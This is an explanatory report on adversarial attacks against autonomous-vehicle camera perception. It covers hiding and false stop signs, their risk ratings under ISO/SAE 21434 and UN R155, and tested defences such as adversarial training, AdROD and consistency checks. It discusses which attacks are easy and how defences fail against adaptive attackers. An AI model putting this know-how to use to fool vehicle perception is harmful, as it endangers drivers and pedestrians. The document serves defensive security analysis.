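NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which Level 2 assistance or higher automation was engaged within the previous 30 seconds. They must report such a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Level 3 and above, they must also report tow-aways and most crashes with only property damage. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, such as when its braking contributes to a collision between other vehicles. A pile-up behind a car that stopped for a false sign could therefore be reportable.

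The order does not require manufacturers to report near misses, such as a car running an altered stop sign without hitting anyone. It also excludes crashes in which only automatic emergency braking acted.

The public files for the current version of the order cover 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that these data are not statistically representative, and that the maker of a Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Companies must pass on new information they receive, but they don't have to look for more. They can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the narrative, where a mention of an altered sign would most likely appear.

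Investigators could miss an attack, because a projection leaves no trace and a police officer may disregard a sticker that looks like graffiti. If ten attacks had caused reportable crashes and investigators had a 5% chance of recognising each one, the chance that they would recognise none would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 100 such crashes, it would be under 1%. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against frequent attacks, but very weak evidence against a few.

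Incident databases use different definitions of an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 159* describes Tencent Keen Security Lab's research on Tesla's Autopilot. The editors have since downgraded it to an "issue" because it no longer meets their criteria, though the entry still lists Tesla drivers as the people allegedly harmed. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025) describes a staged test in which a Tesla drove into a giant photograph of a road. The OECD's monitor labels it an "AI incident" and lists injury and death among the types of harm. Anyone who counts entries without reading them could mistake both experiments for attacks on the public.

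### Similar errors without an attacker

Even without an attack, cars make the errors that attackers try to cause. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, often called phantom braking. In 2020, Burger King made an advertisement from a driver's video in which a Tesla mistook one of the restaurant's signs for a stop sign. These errors resemble appearing attacks, but the sign was not intended to deceive cars.

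Hiding attacks also have natural counterparts. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 robotaxis after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers that were in plain view and undisguised.

Such failures make it more plausible that an attack could produce the same behaviour on a public road. They also make a real attack harder to identify, because investigators already have a common innocent explanation when a car brakes for no apparent reason.

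### How engineers rate an attack

With no known attacks to count, engineers cannot estimate the risk from past frequency. They instead use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a procedure in the vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list its steps:

1. Identify the assets, such as the car's ability to recognise stop signs.
2. Identify the threat scenarios, meaning the ways in which someone could compromise an asset.
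3. Rate the impact of the resulting damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
4. Work out the attack paths, the sequences of actions that would carry out each threat.
5. Rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the criteria for impact come from ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics. An impact is severe if the injuries are life-threatening or fatal, major if they are serious but the victim will probably survive, and moderate if they are light or moderate.

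The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but it gives three examples. The most detailed assigns points for the effort an attack requires, so a higher total means a less feasible attack. A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The standard's example matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces, then gives the risk value:

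| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Two worked ratings

In the hypothetical hiding attack, someone sticks a computed pattern on a stop sign. The target is a driverless car that reads signs by camera and has no map of them. The car enters the junction at speed and a crossing vehicle hits it, causing a severe impact.

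In a hypothetical case of the appearing attack, someone puts up an ordinary picture of a stop sign beside a fast road. If a car brakes for the picture and the driver behind runs into the car and is seriously hurt but survives, the impact is major.

The points below are also assumptions. The hiding attack has two columns, one for the person who develops the pattern and one for someone else who prints it after publication.

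| Factor | Hiding, first attacker | Hiding, follower | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, unguarded sign: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, a car for testing: 4 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
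| Total | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | High |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The first attacker and the follower use the same pattern on the same sign, but the risk value is 2 for the first attacker and 5 for the follower. Breier and Hou found a similar difference for attacks on vehicle electronics. They propose rating each attack for a follower unless there is evidence that every attacker would have to repeat the development work. A software update might force attackers to develop new adversarial patterns, but a car that no longer receives updates would stay exposed.

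The rating also depends heavily on the time estimate. An attack that takes up to a month gets 4 points for time, and one that takes up to six months gets 17. If the first attacker needed only a month, the total would be 15, the feasibility would be medium and the risk value would be 4.

The rating for the appearing attack depends more on the assumed injuries. The value would be 5 if the driver behind died and 3 if the injuries were light. Disguising the false sign would make little difference, because a month of expert work would bring the total to 11, which still counts as high feasibility.

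None of these values is a probability. *Risk Assessment Graphs* avoids the word "probability" for feasibility because the ratings are not statistical estimates. Feasibility ratings describe the effort needed to attempt an attack and do not account for whether the car's tracker, map or other sensors would defeat it. On production cars, a false sign worked far more often than the older hiding attacks, but the two risk values of 5 and 4 do not show that difference.

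### Why other analysts get different answers

The standard's other two example methods produce much lower ratings for physical attacks. One rates feasibility only by the attacker's route, with network attacks rated high, attacks from an adjacent position medium, local attacks low and attacks requiring physical access very low. The other uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software flaws. Breier and Hou calculate that an attack requiring physical access can score at most 0.91 for exploitability. Scores up to 1.05 are rated "very low", so every such attack gets the lowest rating regardless of how well the car resists it.

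If altering a road sign counts as physical access, both methods would give the hiding attack a risk value of 2 and the appearing attack a value of 1. That classification is debatable because the attacker never touches the car. An analyst who chose "adjacent" instead under the first method would get values of 4 and 3.

In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) used a version of the points method to rate published camera attacks. They list 38 attacks in their table but give the number as 35 in the text. Projected images received the highest risk value, 5, while stickers and printed images were rated low or medium. One reason is that many of the printed attacks needed full knowledge of the model, which adds 11 points in this version, while the projections needed no knowledge of it.

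They left out time, however, because they considered it a poor fit for attacks that exploit hardware. Time can contribute as many as 19 points, more than any other factor. Without it, the first attacker's total in the worked example would fall from 28 to 11, and feasibility would rise from very low to high. They also replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had tested each attack. Their ranking is useful for comparing demonstrated attacks, but it probably understates the work needed to develop a new one.

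### What the regulations require

UN Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer to run a certified cybersecurity management system and to show that each vehicle type is protected before it can be approved. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) treats the audit of the manufacturer's system and the assessment of the vehicle type as separate procedures. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. VicOne describes ISO/SAE 21434 as the standard that manufacturers widely use to comply. The United States has no equivalent approval step because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

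Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider, and Trend Micro's *A Roadmap to Secure Connected Cars* counts 69 attack vectors there. Breier and Hou cite stolen cryptographic keys, debug ports left over from development and tampered electronics as examples, none of which resembles a sticker on a stop sign. A manufacturer could still include such a sticker in its analysis, but how thoroughly may depend largely on its own judgement and the approval authority's.

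UN Regulation No. 155 has changed since it entered into force in 2021. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2024 supplement that improves the explanations and examples for spoofing threats. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) includes all changes up to Supplement 3. A further proposal, under review in May 2026, would exempt some equipment connected to the vehicle only for power, but this exemption would not affect perception.

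A different standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers errors without an attacker. It addresses hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. An engineer applying it would treat the Burger King sign as a triggering condition, meaning something in the scene that exposes a weakness. Because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, the same mark on a stop sign could fall under ISO 21448 if it is accidental damage and under ISO/SAE 21434 if somebody designed it to fool cars.

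ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for vehicle systems that use AI, including how developers should choose training data, test a model and monitor it after release. It covers unsafe model outputs even when no component has failed. The guidance is also useful against attacks, because a detector that copes with dirt and graffiti may resist some crude stickers, though not necessarily a pattern computed to fool it.

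Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples. In the text adopted in 2024, this article does not apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future type-approval rules on AI safety components. A carmaker's present duty to consider such attacks therefore comes mainly from vehicle law.

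### Whether a saboteur would bother

Critics of this research often object that a saboteur has easier options. When Keen Security Lab published its road-sticker attack, experts told FreightWaves that it raised safety concerns but fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles (*Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*). Tesla had fixed a separate flaw that let the researchers take over the steering, but it called the sticker attack unrealistic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla’s Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*.

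Breier and Hou's definition of dominance makes the objection precise. One attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least as much damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. Covering a stop sign with a bag takes a minute and no expertise, so it scores 1 in the points method. A car that relies on its camera to find the sign would miss it, so covering the sign dominates using the computed pattern. Because a threat scenario usually takes the rating of its easiest path, a missed stop sign would already have a risk value of 5 without the computed pattern.

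People do sabotage road signs by removing them. In 1996, three teenagers died at a junction near Tampa, Florida, where the stop sign had been pulled out of the ground. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter, but an appeals court later overturned the verdicts. Opponents of robotaxis have also preferred simple methods. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

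The comparison leaves out how long an attack lasts and who notices it. Human drivers would soon notice a bag over a stop sign, and somebody would probably remove it. A sticker that fools only the camera leaves the sign readable, so people keep stopping and may see no reason to report it. The sticker could then stay up for weeks and affect every vulnerable car that passes. An attacker who wants to harm a particular company's cars, or to make a crash look like the software's fault, might consider that worth the extra work.

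This advantage was small when few cars drove without human supervision, and it grows as more do. McAfee's researchers gave a similar reason for their work on speed-limit signs. They told MIT Technology Review that they were studying such attacks ahead of what intelligent systems would later do.

The objection is much weaker against appearing attacks, because showing a car an ordinary picture of a stop sign, like the one on Jason Carr's T-shirt, is as simple as covering a real sign.

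## Defences and how they were tested

Carmakers can't guard every road sign, so most defences work inside the car. They act at different steps between the camera and the brakes:

- Adversarial training changes the detector's weights before anyone drives the car.
- Input cleaning alters each camera image before it reaches the detector, in order to weaken any perturbation.
- Patch masking searches the image for a suspicious region and covers it.
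- Certified defences run the detector on many altered copies of an image and combine the outputs in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee.
- Randomised ensembles run several detectors that differ in ways an attacker can't predict.
- Consistency checks compare outputs across frames, tasks or sensors and raise an alarm if they disagree.

Much of the research on defences concerns image classifiers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists ten earlier surveys, only one of which covers object detection. The list omits the survey by Amirkhani and colleagues, which also covers object detection. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) focuses on detectors but excludes physical attacks, including patches.

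### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training minimises the detector's loss on clean images. Adversarial training instead solves

min over Θ of E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y; Θ)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the detector's training loss. For each image x, the inner step finds the most harmful perturbation δ within the limit ε. The outer step adjusts the weights Θ to reduce the loss on that altered image. If the inner attack takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as much computation. A detector can misclassify an object or misplace its box, so one method, MTD, computes a perturbation to cause each kind of error and trains on whichever raises the total loss more.

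Adversarial training adds no computing time while the vehicle is driving, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) measured this loss for RobustDet, a related design that adjusts the network's filters according to whether an image looks attacked. On a Faster R-CNN model, RobustDet raised mAP under attack from 0.18 to 6.2, which is still nearly useless, and cut mAP on clean images by about a third, from 30.2 to 19.8. Better training settings might recover some of the loss.

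### Several defences on OpenPilot and YOLO

Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 attack made OpenPilot misjudge the distance to the vehicle ahead by 34 metres, tested several defences. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Bit-depth reduction lowers the number of colour shades. Randomisation resizes and pads the image or adds noise. DiffPIR rebuilds the image using a diffusion model trained on natural images. They also retrained the network on a mixture of attacked images.

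The table gives average errors in metres. A positive error makes the vehicle ahead seem too far away, and a negative one makes it seem too close.

| Defence | Strongest attack, 0–20 m | Strongest attack, 60–80 m | Random noise, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.9 | 0.9 | −2.6 |
| Randomisation | 5.0 | −21.3 | −24.2 |
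| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 | −43.0 |
| DiffPIR | 5.0 | −3.8 | −5.3 |

Three of the defences removed most of the error at close range. The study gives no distance errors for defended models on clean images, so the last column is the best available guide to how much the defences would impair normal driving. With randomisation, a vehicle 70 metres ahead would seem to be about 46 metres ahead, which might cause needless braking.

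The error of −43 metres is suspicious. Under the three computed attacks, the same retrained network was off by at most 1.5 metres at that range. Chen and colleagues take the figure as a sign that adversarial training harms accuracy at long range, but it could come from a fault in one run or in the table. The averages include both positive and negative errors, so large errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

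The stop-sign tests used the detector YOLOv8. Median blurring raised mAP from 72.7 to 85.5 under a simple one-step attack, but only from 89.0 to 89.5 under the sticker attack by Eykholt's group. Training on the sticker images alone lowered mAP under the one-step attack to 40.8. Training on mixed attacks raised that score to 88.6 but lowered mAP under the sticker attack to 82.0, compared with 89.0 for the undefended detector.

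Clean-image scores are reported only for contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for altered versions of the same image. Its mAP was above 99 on clean images but never exceeded 79.7 under the one-step attack.

### Finding and masking patches

Masking methods differ in how they locate a patch. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where brightness changes abruptly. Segment-and-Complete (SAC) uses a second network to outline the patch, and Jedi searches for regions with unusually high entropy.

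Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, compared such methods with their own defence, a randomised ensemble. They pasted patterns digitally onto objects and counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong class or placed its box badly. These are some of the success rates:

| Attacked object | No defence | LGS | SAC | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
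|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 52.1% | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person, first pattern | 68.5% | 56.3% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, second pattern | 58.7% | 29.8% | 12.4% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Traffic light | 72.9% | 35.1% | 13.1% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car | 91.3% | 64.8% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

Segment and Complete (SAC) worked well against some adversarial patterns and had no effect on others. Adversarial training on stop signs protected stop signs but not people. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) reduced mean average precision on clean images from 56.2 to 47.2, while SAC reduced it only to 55.8.

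### A different detector for every frame

AdROD is meant to make the detector unpredictable to an attacker. For each frame, the car draws random numbers, and a hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for another network) turns them into small changes to the weights of an ordinary YOLO detector. Generating every weight would take a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters, so AdROD generates two narrow matrices per layer and adds their product to the existing weights. For a layer of 256 × 256 weights, the hypernetwork generates 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This reduces its total size to about 10 million parameters.

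The same random numbers determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within 4 × 4 blocks. ROSA, the defence for salient object detection, also shuffles pixels, but in AdROD each generated detector has its own shuffling order and matching weights. In a test on stop signs, the attack's success rate was 61.3% with changed weights alone, 49.8% with shuffling alone, and 19.5% with both.

AdROD has two versions. AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors on every frame. It keeps their confident boxes and the ten less confident boxes on which they disagree most, since detectors tend to disagree about a real object under attack. It then adds the ordinary detector's boxes. This lowers mAP on clean images from 56.2 to 54.1. AdROD-II normally runs only the ordinary detector and a tracker. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, it generates detectors one by one until they find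 the object again. It can't recover an object that the ordinary detector has never found.

Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker may know the whole design and all the weights, but not the random numbers the car generates. The attacker can place or project patterns in the scene but can't alter the image inside the computer. AdROD protects the detection of real objects but doesn't defend against false ones, although false signs worked far more often than hiding attacks in the tests on production cars.

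### What a certified bound guarantees

The results so far apply to particular attacks, whereas a certified bound covers every perturbation up to a stated size, whatever attack produces it.

*Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* describes how Chiang and colleagues obtained such bounds for detectors using median smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each and takes the median of each output. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has total size ε, the median for the perturbed image must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the outputs for noisy copies of the original image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

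Suppose σ and ε are both 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The percentiles are then Φ(−1) = 16% and Φ(1) = 84%. If a pedestrian's median score is 0.70 and its 16th percentile is 0.45, no perturbation within the limit can push the median below 0.45. With a reporting threshold of 0.25, the smoothed detector will still report the pedestrian.

The limit of 0.25 is very small, however. It applies to the total size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has about 1.23 million values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only 0.25/√1,230,000 = 0.0002, or 0.06 of a brightness level out of 255. The usual digital attack, at 8 levels per value, has a total size of about 35, which is 140 times the limit. A printed patch also far exceeds the limit.

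The guarantee has other limits. It applies to the smoothed detector, not the original, and it holds only with high probability because the program estimates the percentiles from samples. It shows that the output is stable, not that it is correct, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in the clean image could be certified to miss him under attack as well. The number of boxes also varies between copies, so the program must sort and group the boxes before taking medians, which weakens the bound.

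ObjectSeeker provides a certified guarantee against patch attacks. It runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part masked, so that some copies no longer contain the patch. The guarantee holds only when the detector can find the object in those copies. In Wu and colleagues' test on stop signs, ObjectSeeker lowered the attack's success rate only from 72.8% to 65.1%.

### Comparing tasks, cameras and frames

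A car may run several vision models on the same image, and a perturbation rarely affects them all in the same way. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A detection from one model matches a detection from the other if they overlap enough and have the same class. Their defence calculates the share of each model's detections that have a match, then takes the harmonic mean of the two shares as the consistency score. For example, if the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight and six match, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The defence raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

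The tests used 30 pairs of models and attacks on 1,000 driving images from BDD100K. The best pairs, which had similar architectures, distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an AUC of 99.9%. Perturbations transferred between these models but produced different false objects in each, so the outputs disagreed strongly.

These perturbations disrupted detections across the whole image. An attack that hid one pedestrian among ten objects would leave a score of about 0.95, so the 99.9% figure is weak evidence about such attacks.

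*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents attacks on end-to-end driving systems that caused collisions in simulation, along with an attack detector. The detector takes images from three cameras with overlapping views, at the current and previous time steps. One part of the network compares the cameras and another compares the two time steps. The detector outputs one of four labels: normal, blurred, ghost objects or coloured stripes.

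The detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. The test used a different simulated route from the training but the same three attacks. A comparison method trained only on normal images recognised the blur but none of the ghost-object images. This suggests that unfamiliar attacks are much harder to recognise than those in the training data.

Comparing sensors can expose attacks that affect only one of them, but the car still has to decide which sensor to believe.

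### Testing with attacks designed for the defence

Researchers often test a defence on perturbations computed for the undefended model. This shows only whether those perturbations still work on the defended model. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account from the start, as a serious attacker would.

An average success rate over known attacks can also mislead, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Across Wu and colleagues' ten combinations of object and pattern, attacks on SAC succeeded 48% of the time on average, but the rates ranged from 6% to 85%. For AdROD-I, the highest rate was 29%.

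*Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* warns that many defences have faced only one standard attack, projected gradient descent. Only one of the defences it covers addresses latency attacks. Chen and colleagues seem to have tested their retrained models on stored attacked images, not on new attacks computed against those models. Sahu and colleagues state that their attacker doesn't know about the detector.

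Wu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on AdROD-I, digitally and on stop signs. The success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%, even when the attacker knew everything except the random numbers. But several of the better-informed attacks did worse than the uninformed one, with rates as low as 15.3%. An attacker who knows more can always use the simpler attack, so these low rates probably mean the search failed to find a good pattern. The 25.7% is therefore a lower bound on the success rate an informed attacker could achieve.

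Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested an adaptive attack that tries to make their two models agree. The check's AUC was still 0.95, but the attack cut the object detector's mAP from 29.8 to 1.2. The check is less reliable against an attacker who knows about it, and such an attacker can still do almost as much damage.

An attack that is too weak makes any defence look good. In Chen and colleagues' stop-sign test, the attack that was strongest on distance lowered YOLOv8's mAP only to 95.1, while random noise lowered it to 70.5. Surviving the distance attack is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works.

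### The time available per frame

A camera recording 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one, and a camera recording 30 leaves 33. Wu and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as a typical deadline for perception. The table shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h while each defence runs. The times come from different computers, so small differences between them mean little.

| Defence | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
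|---|---|---|
| AD² attack detector | 0.16 ms | 2 mm |
| Median blurring and similar | About 20 ms | 0.3 m |
| Consistency check, including both models | 50 ms | 0.7 m |
| AdROD-II, under attack | 72 ms on average | 1.0 m |
| AdROD-I | 185 ms | 2.6 m |
| DiffPIR | 1–2 s | 14–28 m |
| ObjectSeeker | About 1.4 s | 20 m |
| Median smoothing, 2,000 copies | About 30 s | 415 m |

The last two times are estimates. They assume that each run of the detector takes 15 milliseconds, as undefended YOLO did on the vehicle computer Wu and colleagues used. Both defences that offer guarantees are currently far too slow for driving.

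AdROD-II meets the 100-millisecond deadline on average, but a safety deadline has to hold for every frame, and a frame that needs all ten generated detectors would take nearly 200 milliseconds.

### Tests on roads and in closed loop

AdROD is the most broadly tested of these defences. Wu and colleagues fixed a printed pattern to a stop sign on a private road and filmed it from an approaching vehicle. The undefended detector missed the sign in every frame filmed from between 8 and 4 metres away. Over the whole approach, the attack's success rate was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

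AdROD was less effective on recordings from another team's vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, where the attacks still succeeded in 22% to 34% of frames. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 30 frames per pattern.

They also ran a closed-loop test in OpenCDA, a driving system linked to the CARLA simulator. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time. At 40 km/h, the undefended car missed more than half of its stops even when the pattern was weakened. With the standard pattern, the car using AdROD-I missed none, even when the researchers slowed perception to 5 frames a second. The car using AdROD-II occasionally missed a stop at 40 km/h, and did so more often when perception was slower.

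Chen, Monteuuis and Petit ran their check live on a test vehicle that approached a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it. The program only logged an alarm, so the test doesn't show how the vehicle would have responded. Sahu and colleagues tested their attack detector only on recorded simulator images, although they had a closed-loop simulation available. Chen and colleagues tested their defences on stored images and video, never while OpenPilot was driving.

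### What the car should do after an alarm

Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could stop safely or switch to a backup controller, but they leave both to future work. AdROD-II issues a warning if it can't recover a missing object for some time, then turns its extra detectors off to save computing power. Wu and colleagues don't say how the car should react to the warning.

The right response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are false. Sahu and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. With 95% confidence, that rules out only false alarm rates above about 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, a rate of 0.17% would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds, and making an emergency stop each time would be more dangerous than the attack. Requiring several alarms in a row would help but would delay the response.

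An attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose. If every alarm stopped the car in its lane, a pattern too weak to hide a pedestrian could still block a road or cause a rear-end collision.

A gradual response seems safer. If one tracked object suddenly disappears, the car can keep it on the object list and slow down until another sensor or a clear view confirms whether it is still there. If the whole camera image seems unreliable, the car can rely more on its other sensors, leave more room and pull over if the problem lasts. With the braking values used earlier, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 21 metres to 9. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, the car would take 2.8 seconds to slow that much, which gives a following driver time to react.

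In a Level 2 car, the alarm can also prompt the driver to take over, but at 50 km/h the car travels 35 metres in the 2.5 seconds a driver may need to react. The car should therefore start slowing down when it warns the driver.
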